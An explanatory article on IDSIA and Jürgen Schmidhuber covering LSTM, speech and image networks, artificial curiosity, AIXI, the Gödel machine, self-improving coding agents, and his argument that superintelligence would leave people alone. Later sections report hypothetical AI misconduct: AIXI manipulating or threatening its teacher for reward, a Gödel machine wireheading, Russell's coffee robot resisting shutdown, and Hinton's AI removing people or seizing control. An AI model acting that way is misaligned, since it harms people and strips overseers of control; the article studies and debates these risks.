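# IDSIA, Jürgen Schmidhuber and the case against fearing AI catastrophe

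## What is IDSIA, and what did it contribute to deep learning?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist born in Munich in 1963, has worked since 1995 at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence, known by its Italian initials, IDSIA. It is a public research institute in Lugano, in the Italian-speaking Swiss canton of Ticino, and is affiliated with both the university USI (Università della Svizzera italiana) and the university of applied sciences SUPSI. IDSIA is known abroad largely for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights, until the program gives the right outputs.

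The institute figures in the dispute over the dangers of AI because some of its researchers went beyond pattern recognition and worked on theories of general, self-improving machines, such as Marcus Hutter's mathematical model AIXI, when few laboratories did. Shane Legg, a graduate of IDSIA, later co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for $500 million (USI, 2021). Schmidhuber expects machines to surpass people but argues that this is not a catastrophe to fear. This is his own opinion, not the institute's position.

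Four terms recur in the dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do the full range of tasks people can, including, for Schmidhuber, physical work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

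### The institute

Angelo Dalle Molle (1908–2002), an Italian entrepreneur and philanthropist, founded IDSIA in Lugano in 1988. He hoped that technical progress and human development together would improve the quality of life. In the second half of the 1960s he was imagining car sharing, and soon afterwards he put a billion lire into computers for the family business. Carlo Lepori, a former director of IDSIA, recalled at the institute's 35th anniversary that Dalle Molle wanted machines to understand people, so that people would not have to talk to computers in binary code (USI, 2023). Dalle Molle set up a Swiss trust to pay for research free of university bureaucracy. According to SUPSI, he also founded two sister institutes, IDIAP in Martigny and ISSCo in Geneva.

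In its early years, IDSIA received public money as well as the foundation's, but by 1993 it was close to shutting. Mauro Martinoni, the official then in charge of the canton's university project, recalled that the institute had a good reputation in the rest of Switzerland but a poor one in Ticino, and that "the idea was to close it down". Lepori and a colleague, Luca Maria Gambardella, persuaded him that the institute had a future.

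Schmidhuber came to IDSIA from Munich in 1995. In 2000 the institute became affiliated with USI and SUPSI, both then young institutions. Support from the canton, competitive research grants and contracts with companies eventually replaced the foundation's money. USI names Lepori, Gambardella and Schmidhuber as former directors. Gambardella led the institute for 25 years, so his time as director overlapped with Schmidhuber's. Andrea Emilio Rizzoli became interim head in April 2020 and director that December (USI, *Prof. Andrea Emilio Rizzoli has been appointed as Director of IDSIA*, 2020).

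In September 2023 the institute had 130 staff under Rizzoli, with three scientific directors: Schmidhuber, Marco Zaffalon and Cesare Alippi. SUPSI listed the same four people in the same posts in 2026. Schmidhuber's main appointment, however, is now at the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, where he has directed the AI Initiative since 2021. USI now lists him as an adjunct professor. When the Italian institute AI4I announced a lecture of his in March 2026, it also listed him as co-chair of KAUST's centre for generative AI.

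Much of IDSIA's current work has little to do with debates about superintelligence. At a summit in Zurich in autumn 2026, its researchers ran a workshop on reliable AI and keeping control of data, and presented work in health and materials science, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Dal Ticino a Zurigo, ecco i pionieri dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). One of the projects, a collaboration with Ticino's public hospitals and the firm Ex Machina, drafts discharge letters for patients.

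### The vanishing gradient

IDSIA's best-known contribution began as a solution to a problem in training recurrent neural networks. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence step by step and carries an internal state from one step to the next, which suits it to speech, text or sensor readings. Training compares the network's output with the correct one, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The numbers that give these directions are called the gradient. In a recurrent network, the calculation has to run backwards through time, because something the network read at step 1 may cause a mistake at step 100.

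Each step backwards multiplies the error signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, after 100 steps the signal has shrunk to about 0.00003 of its original size. If it is 1.1, the signal has grown nearly 14,000-fold, which makes the weights swing wildly. Shrinkage, called the "vanishing gradient", is harder to notice because the network keeps learning from the last few steps, while anything earlier has almost no influence on the weights.

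Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's at the Technical University of Munich, worked this out in his 1991 diploma thesis. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber summarised the argument in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1996). Along any single path through the network, the factor at each step is the weight of a connection times the slope of the unit's activation function, the curve that turns a unit's input into its output. The usual curve at the time was the logistic sigmoid, an S-shape running from 0 to 1, whose slope never exceeds 0.25. The factor can therefore reach 1 only if the weight is at least 4. With a weight of 1, ten steps cut the signal to less than a millionth. A real network has many such paths, whose contributions add up or cancel, so the guarantee is looser. In a network of n units, exponential decay is certain if every weight stays below 4/n.

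The obvious remedies fail. Larger weights push a unit towards the flat ends of the S-curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment bigger, amplifies recent and distant signals equally, so the recent ones still outweigh the distant ones by the same ratio.

### Long short-term memory

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber began by requiring the factor to be exactly 1. A unit meets this requirement if its activation function is linear and it feeds its value back to itself with a weight fixed at 1. Such a unit holds its value indefinitely, and an error signal inside it travels back through earlier time steps at full strength. They called this loop the constant error carousel.

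On its own the loop is not much use, since the unit must also connect to the rest of the network. Suppose a network reading a text has to remember, hundreds of characters later, that a quotation mark is still open. An ordinary incoming weight would have to let the quotation mark in and then keep every later character out, and one number cannot do both. The outgoing weight has the same difficulty: it must deliver the stored value when the closing mark is due and otherwise keep that value from disturbing other units. Long short-term memory (LSTM) solves this with gates, small units that learn to output a number between 0 and 1 depending on the current context, and that multiply whatever passes through them. In today's notation the original memory cell follows the rule

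c(t) = c(t−1) + i(t)g(t)

where c(t) is the content of the cell at step t, g(t) is the candidate for storage computed from the current input, and i(t) is the input gate. With i(t) near 1 the cell takes the new material in, and with i(t) near 0 it keeps what it has. A second gate, the output gate, controls how much of the content the rest of the network receives.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) described this design in a journal paper with the same title as the report. It could learn dependencies across more than 1,000 steps, and it succeeded more often and learned faster than the recurrent methods they compared it with. The tests used artificial data, built so that the relevant input and the required output lay far apart. They showed that the mechanism worked, but not yet whether it would be useful for speech or language. The method also needed little computation, because it follows the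 error back through time only inside the memory cells, so the work per time step grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

The 1997 cell had no means of forgetting. Its content is a running sum, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had themselves noticed that the sum drifts if the inputs are mostly positive or mostly negative. Short, separate training sequences hide the defect, because the programmer resets the cell at the start of each. In a continuous stream with no marked endings the content can grow until the network breaks down. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, added a third gate, the forget gate f(t), which gives the version that most people now mean by LSTM:

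c(t) = f(t)c(t−1) + i(t)g(t)

When the forget gate's value f(t) is 1, the cell works like the original LSTM cell, and when it is 0, the cell erases its previous state. Every earlier algorithm, including the original LSTM, failed on continual versions of the standard test problems, but LSTM with the forget gate solved them easily.

The same equation shows why the learning signal survives. Along the direct route from one cell state to the next, a small change in c(t−1) changes c(t) by f(t) times as much, so the error is multiplied by f(t) on its way back. If f stays at 0.999 for 100 steps, about 90 per cent of the signal is left. At 0.99 about 37 per cent is left, and at 0.9 about 0.003 per cent. With a forget gate, the signal can vanish again, but the network now learns when to let that happen. It can keep f near 1 while information is useful and lower it afterwards.

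LSTM was developed in both Munich and Lugano. Hochreiter did his 1991 analysis in Munich, before Schmidhuber moved. The name LSTM first appeared in a 1995 technical report from Munich, and by the December 1996 revision Hochreiter was still writing from Munich and Schmidhuber from Lugano. The forget gate was developed at IDSIA, where it first circulated in an internal report in 1999.

### From speech to images

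To be practical for speech recognition, LSTM also had to learn from recordings that weren't aligned with their transcripts. A recording consists of hundreds of short slices of sound and its transcript of perhaps twenty letters, and nobody has marked which slice belongs to which letter. Recurrent networks needed that marking for training, and then needed a separate program to turn their outputs into text. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) introduced a method, CTC, that removed both needs. At every slice, the network assigns a probability to each possible label and to an extra "blank". Merging repeated labels and then deleting blanks turns a string of slice labels into a transcript, so "C, C, blank, A, T, T" becomes "CAT", as do many other strings. Training raises the combined probability of all the strings that reduce to the correct transcript,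 so the network learns the alignment without being given it.

On TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded English speech, Graves and colleagues got better results with CTC than with either a hidden Markov model, the established statistical method, or a hybrid of such a model and a recurrent network. The group later applied CTC to connected handwriting, which presents the same difficulty because the letters run into one another.

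For images, the institute used a different kind of network, the convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture to detect local features. Between the filtering layers, it shrinks the picture by keeping only the strongest response in each small region, a step called max pooling. The idea was decades old by 2011, but Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier and their colleagues at IDSIA scaled it up by using graphics processors, the chips made for video games. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) estimates that these trained big networks more than 50 times faster than standard processors. At that speed, training on labelled examples alone was enough. Many researchers then believed that deep networks first needed a round of learning without labels, and the IDSIA results were strong evidence that they did not.

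*High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011) reported error rates of 0.35 per cent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 19.51 per cent on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A year later, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reduced these to 0.23 and 11.21 per cent by averaging the predictions of several networks. The new MNIST error rate was close to that of people, who misread about 0.2 per cent of the digits.

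The result that drew most attention came from a contest in recognising German traffic signs, held in 2011 in connection with a neural network conference in San Jose. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, describe how they built it from about ten hours of video shot from a moving car, which yielded 51,840 images of signs in 43 classes. IDSIA won the preliminary online round by a hair, with 1.02 per cent errors against 1.03 for Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun, as Schmidhuber notes in the survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). The final was another matter. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results* give these shares of correct answers, from which the error rates follow:

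| Entry | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| IDSIA, committee of convolutional networks | 99.46% | 0.54% |
| Human performance | 98.84% | 1.16% |
| Sermanet and LeCun, convolutional network | 98.31% | 1.69% |
| Random forests (a method without neural networks) | 96.14% | 3.86% |

IDSIA's system made fewer than half as many errors as people did, and Schmidhuber calls this the first superhuman result in visual pattern recognition in a controlled competition. The claim is sound for this task. The human average came from 32 people who sorted batches of 400 images, with enlarged and contrast-enhanced copies beside the originals, so they had a fair chance. But the task was to name a sign that someone had already found and cut out of the scene. A driver also has to spot the sign, and sees it in context and from several distances. The system also needed a lot of computing power. It combined 25 networks,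 which took 37 hours to train on four graphics processors.

Schmidhuber's team won two more contests in 2012, one for finding dividing cells in images of breast cancer tissue and one for tracing the outlines of neurons in microscope images. By his count in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), the neuron contest was the team's eighth international win since 2009. Also in 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto won the much larger ImageNet contest, likewise using a convolutional network on graphics processors. Most histories date the start of the deep learning boom to that victory.

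### Where LSTM stands now

LSTM was the dominant technique in language processing for much of the 2010s, in both research and commercial products. Transformers, a design from 2017, have since replaced it there. An LSTM compresses the past into a state that it passes from step to step. A transformer instead lets each word draw directly on the words before it, so the error signal does not have to cross a long chain of steps. It can also process all the words of a text at once during training, while an LSTM has to finish one step before it begins the next, which leaves much of the capacity of modern chips unused.

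The transformer still uses an idea from the LSTM cell. Each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so the error can pass back through the layers along that sum with a factor of 1, as it does through time steps in the LSTM. In 2015, Schmidhuber's group used this principle, with gates, to build very deep networks called highway networks. The residual network, published by others later that year, left out the gates and became the standard.

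Recurrent networks retain one clear advantage. Their computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, while a standard transformer's grows with the square of the length. Hochreiter, now a professor in Linz and founder of the company NXAI, has built on this with xLSTM, a revised LSTM. In an August 2026 talk, summarised in *Recording available* (Maier, 2026), he presented xLSTM as an architecture for machines and robots that act in the physical world. TiRex, a general-purpose model for time series, already runs on it. Its use in robotics is more of a plan so far. Hochreiter's own summary lists what a robot would need besides prediction, including a memory of past episodes that lets it recognise a familiar situation. SUPSI's *Machine Learning and Artificial Neural Networks* still lists recurrent networks among IDSIA's research directions.

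### The quarrel over credit

Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on deep learning. Schmidhuber had complained as early as 2015 that the three "heavily cite each other" and "fail to credit the pioneers of the field", and has since published detailed lists of ideas that he says others had first. LeCun told *The New York Times* that Schmidhuber "keeps claiming credit he doesn't deserve for many, many things". Schmidhuber replied that LeCun had not given a single example. Some of Schmidhuber's claims are supported by the dates. Hochreiter's thesis on the vanishing gradient preceded a very similar analysis by Bengio and colleagues by three years, and IDSIA's traffic-sign victory came a year before Toronto's on ImageNet. Other claims depend on how similar two ideas must be for the earlier one to deserve credit. Schmidhuber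 regards generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, as a special case of the competing networks he described in 1991, and dates alone can't settle whether he is right. IDSIA also borrowed from LeCun. The networks with which it beat his team in 2011 were based on his improvements to a design by the Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima, as Cireşan and colleagues acknowledged in their report.

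## How did Schmidhuber and his colleagues plan to build general AI?

For Schmidhuber, LSTM and the image networks were steps towards an older goal. As a teenager in Bavaria he worshipped Einstein, but he came to think that one could go further than physics and "build a better physicist", as he told Bloomberg in an interview quoted in *AGI in the Alps* (2018). In a July 2026 podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), he said, as he has since the 1970s, that he wants to build an AI within his lifetime that learns to become smarter than he is, so that he can retire.

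The plan rests on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own method of improving itself. The mathematician I. J. Good speculated in the 1960s that this could set off an "intelligence explosion", but gave no procedure for it. Schmidhuber proposed one in his 1987 diploma thesis in Munich. He started from genetic programming, in which a computer generates many programs, tests them and makes altered copies of the best. He then applied the method to itself, so that a second level evolves better ways of altering programs, a third evolves better ways of doing that, and so on. The thesis abstract, which Langdon reproduces in an online bibliography, starts from the premise that a small number of algorithms cannot capture the essence of learning. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, calls the thesis's algorithms the first concrete ones for recursive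 self-improvement. Computing cost about 100 million times as much then as it does now, so there was little chance to test them.

### Artificial curiosity

A machine that learns by itself needs something to do when nobody is rewarding it. Since 1990 Schmidhuber has divided the work between two neural networks. One is a world model, which learns to predict the results of the agent's actions. The other is a controller, which chooses the actions. Once the world model is good enough, the controller can use it to test plans before trying them in reality. Schmidhuber compares the pair to a baby that waves its hand and gradually learns to predict what it will see.

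The difficulty is to decide which experiments deserve a reward. Schmidhuber's first version, in 1990, rewarded the controller for the model's prediction errors. That drives the agent towards the unknown, but it has an obvious flaw: a screen full of random noise produces errors for ever, so the agent could sit in front of it and collect. From 1991 he rewarded improvement in the predictions instead. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, put the idea in its general form, using the fact that whatever a program can predict it can also store in fewer bits. The reward is the number of bits saved:

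reward = L_old(h) − L_new(h)

Here h is the agent's whole history of actions and observations, L_old(h) is the length to which the agent could compress it before the latest learning, and L_new(h) is the length afterwards. If learning shrinks the same data from 1,000 bits to 700, the agent gets a reward of 300. If a second round shrinks it to 690, the agent gets only 10 more, so it will do better to look elsewhere. The agent gets no reward for random noise, because noise that took 1,000 bits still takes 1,000 after any amount of learning. It gets none for a dark room either, because it can describe the room in a few bits from the start.

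Schmidhuber's favourite example of progress is Newton's law of gravity, a very short program that compresses many observations of falling apples. He extends the principle to art, music and jokes, identifying beauty with a short description and interest with how fast the description is getting shorter. This extension is much more speculative. The formula counts the bits saved regardless of what they describe, so 300 bits saved on a wallpaper pattern count as much as 300 saved on the motion of the planets.

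Curiosity was meant to help the agent reach other goals. In many realistic tasks, external rewards are so rare that an agent could wander for a very long time before finding one. Schmidhuber assumes that an agent with a better explanation of the past will find them sooner. He acknowledges that this ignores the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat".

### AIXI

Curiosity guides an agent's exploration but doesn't define how the best possible agent would act. To address this, Marcus Hutter, a postdoctoral researcher with Schmidhuber, developed AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the first paper on AIXI, dates from April 2000 and lists a Munich address. By the 2003 overview, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter was writing from IDSIA.

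AIXI lives in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, and this continues until the last cycle, m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the choice of action in one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Because AIXI's world is unknown, it considers every computer program q that could be generating its observations and rewards. The last sum covers only programs that, given the actions, reproduce everything AIXI has observed so far and the particular future being considered. Each program gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler worlds count for more. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now to the end. The alternating sums and maxima average over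 the world's possible responses and pick the best action at each step, much as a chess player looks ahead through moves and replies.

Suppose only two programs still fit the evidence, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one gets 2³ = 8 times as much weight, so its probability is 8/9. Action A earns 1 point if the shorter program is true, action B earns 10 points if the longer one is, and each earns nothing otherwise. On average A earns 8/9 of a point and B earns 10/9, so AIXI chooses B, even though B will probably earn nothing.

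No computer can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and there is no general way to tell whether a given program will eventually produce its next output or run for ever. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nobody could tell when it had settled. A restricted version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each at most t steps per cycle. It is computable, but the work per cycle grows as t × 2^l. If l is 100 bits, the length of about a dozen typed characters, there are about 10³⁰ programs to consider for each action.

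AIXI has been more useful as a standard for intelligence than as a design for building it. Hutter and Shane Legg used it to define intelligence as an agent's ability to perform well in a large range of environments. A rough approximation learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and Pac-Man without knowing the rules, though these results are modest compared with the theory. Hutter also described a thought experiment in which AIXI has a robot's body and a human teacher gives it part of its reward. He noted that it might "manipulate or threaten" the teacher to get more, and he left it to further mathematics to determine whether such an agent would be friendly or psychopathic.

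### The Gödel machine

AIXI and AIXItl never change their own programs, but Schmidhuber wanted a machine that could. In the 1990s he had built learners that altered themselves and periodically undid any changes that had not been followed by a faster intake of reward. The Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, has to show that a change is good before making it (Schmidhuber, 2003, *Gödel Machines*).

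The machine starts with two programs running side by side. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs. So that the machine can prove things about itself, the designer supplies axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility function u, which is usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

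The proof searcher writes candidate rewrites of the machine's code and tries to derive from the axioms that one of them is worth making. For a rewrite at a time t₁, it must prove this theorem:

u(switch to the new code at t₁) > u(keep the old code at t₁)

When a proof is complete, the machine checks that t₁ has not already passed, sets a single bit from 0 to 1, waits until t₁, and then hands control to the new code. The new code may replace anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

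For example, suppose the machine will run for 1,000 seconds and earns 1 point per second. It finds a rewrite that takes 50 seconds to install, during which it earns nothing, and that then raises its rate to 1.2 points per second. If further searching would find nothing else, the machine should switch, because switching yields 950 × 1.2 = 1,140 points and staying the same yields 1,000. But suppose the rewrite would delete the proof searcher, which would otherwise find, after another 100 seconds, a different rewrite that takes just as long to install and earns 1.5 points per second. Waiting then yields 100 + 850 × 1.5 = 1,375 points. The theorem that switching now is better is therefore false, so the machine cannot prove it (assuming the axioms are consistent), and it keeps searching.

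Schmidhuber calls the rewrites "globally optimal" because the alternative, keeping the old code, includes continuing to search for other rewrites. A rewrite that passes the test is therefore better than waiting for a better one. The same reasoning covers later rewrites, because u already includes their expected effects.

"Optimal" is a weaker claim here than it sounds. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. It also has to find the proofs in time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their length. In a language with 16 instructions, a program of ten instructions gets roughly a trillionth of the total. The searcher is optimal only in the sense that this slowdown factor does not grow with the difficulty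 of the problem. Schmidhuber replies that the machine can rewrite the searcher too, and that it only has to prove which of the two utilities is larger, without calculating either exactly. Doubling the speed of a subroutine might be easy to justify in this way, but the machine must still find that first proof with the slow searcher.

The larger limitation is in u, which Schmidhuber describes in a paper titled *2006* (2007) as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function". The theorem holds for any such function that can be written down formally, so human welfare counts only if the designer has included it, and only as well as the designer has defined it. In one of Schmidhuber's own examples, if the most rewarding thing to do is to stimulate a pleasure centre over and over as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software and do just that. The machine can change u only if the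 change is provably better by the old u, which would protect a badly chosen goal from later tampering as firmly as a well-chosen one. If the axioms about the environment are wrong, even a valid proof can justify a harmful rewrite. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts the design to language models, also takes both the axioms and the utility function as given from outside.

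### NNAISENSE

In 2014 Schmidhuber and four former students founded NNAISENSE in Lugano, according to BloombergQuint's *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget*. The company's stated aim, which still appears in USI's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, was to build "the first practical general purpose AI". Schmidhuber says it planned to do this in the physical world, with machines that learn world models and use them to plan.

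NNAISENSE earned money from more specific work. Its entry on startup.ch lists projects in steel and glass production, robotics, 3D printing, autonomous vehicles and renewable energy. In October 2025 the German fund manager ACATIS (2025) announced that it had bought the whole company after a partnership of more than ten years. NNAISENSE remains in Lugano, but it now develops its main product, a "Large Investing Model" that generates possible market scenarios, exclusively for ACATIS. Schmidhuber says the original plan was probably too early and too ambitious for its time. The company did not produce the general-purpose AI in ten years of trying, but one company's change of business is weak evidence about whether the ideas behind it work.

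### From proofs to tests

Researchers put the Gödel machine into practice after dropping its requirement for proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) judged that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice, and had the system test them instead. Schmidhuber was not on the team, which came from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Tokyo company Sakana AI.

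Their system is a coding agent, a language model with software that gives it tools and a way of working. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive. The agent reads the records of its own performance on programming tasks, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The program then tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one later. Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agents gave themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

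In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), Wang, Piękos and colleagues, a KAUST team that included Schmidhuber, changed how the system picks which agent to build on. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that an agent that programs better will also be better at improving itself. Wang and colleagues found only a weak link between an agent's own score and the success of its descendants. The Darwin machine's measure had correlations with that success of 0.29 and 0.38 on the two benchmarks. They therefore judge an agent by the combined results of the agent and its descendants. If an agent passes 50 of 100 tests and its descendants pass 30 of 100, the family scores 40 per cent. A weaker agent that passes 40, with descendants that pass 70, scores 55 per cent and gets more chances to produce new versions. This family measure had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63.

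Both teams used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to make changes to existing Python software, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages:

| System | Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 56.7% |
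| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 tasks | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 20.3% | 30.5% |

The two teams used different language models, so the rows do not show which method is better. When Wang and colleagues ran both methods from the same starting point, the Darwin machine solved 32 of the 60 tasks (53.3 per cent) and their own method solved 34. The margin is thin, although their method used less than half the processor time. The gains over the starting agents are more convincing. When Zhang and colleagues put their best agent's software around a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score rose from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent, so the software had not only adapted to one model.

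Wang and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of an agent's future descendants would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions, but their assumptions remove much of the original problem. They assume that tests can be repeated at will, that proofs use no resources, and that only the final agent counts. Schmidhuber's machine had a single lifetime, and every second it spent thinking used up some of it. The 2025 systems also improve only the software around a language model, which stays frozen, and the Darwin machine cannot change the rules for picking parents, which people wrote. These systems depend on a test score much as the Gödel machine depended on its utility function u. Zhang and colleagues warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, a loop that optimises it could amplify misaligned behaviour from one generation to the next. They ran everything in sealed-off environments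 with time limits.

Others have continued this line of work. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that a successor, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), scored 78.3 per cent on the 60 tasks and 93.3 per cent on Polyglot. The successor ran on a newer language model, Qwen3.6, so an unknown part of the improvement is due to the model.

### Language models, robots and the remaining distance

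By September 2026 companies were advertising recursive self-improvement as their business, and Schmidhuber published his note on its history since 1987. To meet his standard, the learning algorithm itself must be open to change in any computable way, within a framework that keeps only the useful changes. Adjusting a few settings does not count, nor does carrying skills over from one task to another. By that standard the Darwin and Huxley machines are partial cases. Schmidhuber adds that "full" self-improvement will also need hardware that improves itself in the physical world.

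On 24 September, Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) announced that Schmidhuber was joining the company as Chief Scientific Advisor while keeping his existing posts, and would help guide its new Recursive Self-Improvement Lab. The company credits his ideas with shaping the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also plans to build world models for industry and robotics.

When asked in the July podcast whether a language model could lead to AGI by itself, Schmidhuber said the answer was "a clear no". He accepts that a large language model can serve as the world model in his 1990 design, but says it lacks the other half, a controller that uses the world model to plan and gathers new data through its own experiments. In his view, AI works well only behind the screen, and no AI in the physical world can do what a plumber or a small boy can do.

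Schmidhuber blames the robots' bodies. Computing has become ten times cheaper every five years, or a million times cheaper in thirty, while he guesses that walking robots have improved by "maybe a factor of three" in twenty-five. About twenty years ago he worked with the iCub, a robot the size of a small child that invented its own experiments. After about three experiments, a tendon in a finger would break and a technician had to come. A human hand, by contrast, has millions of sensors and heals itself. The figures are rough, and the comparison is loose because dexterity, unlike the price of computing, has no agreed unit. But the breakages are a real obstacle for any plan that depends on learning by trial and error in the physical world.

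In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics and often completed programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Many of these systems worked as agents that plan, use tools and check their results, so their successes do not refute a claim about language models alone. But the successes weaken the suggestion that a machine must learn like a baby, with a body, before it can outdo experts. A system without a body that proves what mathematicians could not is some way towards the "better physicist".

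Schmidhuber thinks the turning point will be a robot just clever enough to learn to operate all existing machines, because such robots could then build more of themselves and improve the design. He expects this in the "not so distant future" and gives no date, though he still hopes to see the prediction he made as a teenager come true in his lifetime.

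## Why does Schmidhuber think superintelligent machines would leave people alone?

Schmidhuber sees the robot that can operate all existing machines as only the beginning. Robots that build more robots don't need air or mild weather, so their industry can grow where people cannot live. In the July 2026 podcast that StationLM transcribed, he expects it to spread into space, probably to Mercury before the Moon. In his 2017 Scientific American essay *Falling Walls*, he predicts that robot factories in the asteroid belt and beyond will transform the solar system, then the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, and the rest of the reachable universe within billions of years. This doesn't require faster-than-light travel, and AIs can send themselves by radio once receivers are in place.

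People play little part in this future. The podcast's host, Alex Kantrowitz, read out Schmidhuber's remark from an older Bloomberg interview that anyone who stays human "for nostalgic reasons" will not be "a major decision maker". Schmidhuber replied that his opinion had not changed. If a person's mind could be copied into a computer, he said, the copy could have a million eyes and a brain 10 billion times as powerful. Accepting these additions would soon make it nothing like a person, but its competitors would ignore it if it refused them. Even the enlarged minds would have to compete with AIs that never had a human past and so carry none of its "evolutionary ballast".

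Schmidhuber thus agrees with people who fear AI that humanity will lose control of the future, but he denies that this is a disaster. He predicts that the machines will leave people alive and largely undisturbed, and he also makes a value judgement. Humans will play no significant role in spreading intelligence through the cosmos, he writes in the essay, "but that's OK", because human civilisation is one step on the universe's path towards higher complexity.

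Evidence about machines is relevant to Schmidhuber's prediction, but it cannot settle the value judgement. Existential risk includes more than extinction, so a world in which people survive but decide nothing important could count as an existential catastrophe. Whether it does depends largely on whether one regards the machines as humanity's heirs. Schmidhuber's arguments for the prediction are easier to test.

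### Interest in other machines

Schmidhuber's best-known argument is that superintelligent machines will have little interest in people. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he says that most beings are interested mainly in those like themselves, as politicians are in other politicians and frogs in other frogs, because they share goals and so could be partners or rivals. He concludes that superintelligent AIs will be interested in other superintelligent AIs. He compares this to how people treat ants. People are much smarter than ants but don't set out to kill them all, and there are still far more ants than people.

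The Falling Walls essay adds an argument about resources. Space is hostile to people but suits robots built for it, and the Earth's biosphere receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. A machine that needs energy and raw materials will find nearly all of them elsewhere. The argument is attractive because it assumes only that machines will prefer to go where most of the resources are, not that they will be kind or that their designers will have given them good values.

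Ants, however, are a poor example of safety. People building a road will pave over an ant nest without hating the ants. Ants have survived as a group because they are small, breed fast and can live almost anywhere. Humans are large, breed slowly and depend on farmland and a fairly stable climate, so they are more like the animals that people have wiped out by hunting or crowded off their land. Schmidhuber's premise about shared interests also works against him in the early stages, while people still control the power stations and chip factories and can switch machines off. This makes them the sort of rivals that he says an intelligent being will pay attention to.

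A machine can harm people without being interested in them. Whatever its goal, it will usually achieve more if it keeps running, has more energy and equipment, and meets no interference. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into a general argument about instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only as means to something else. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even if nobody programmed the robot to value its own existence, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

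Geoffrey Hinton restated the argument in September 2026, in an interview that Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Hinton imagined an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that the best way was to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to live better. But Hinton thought that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

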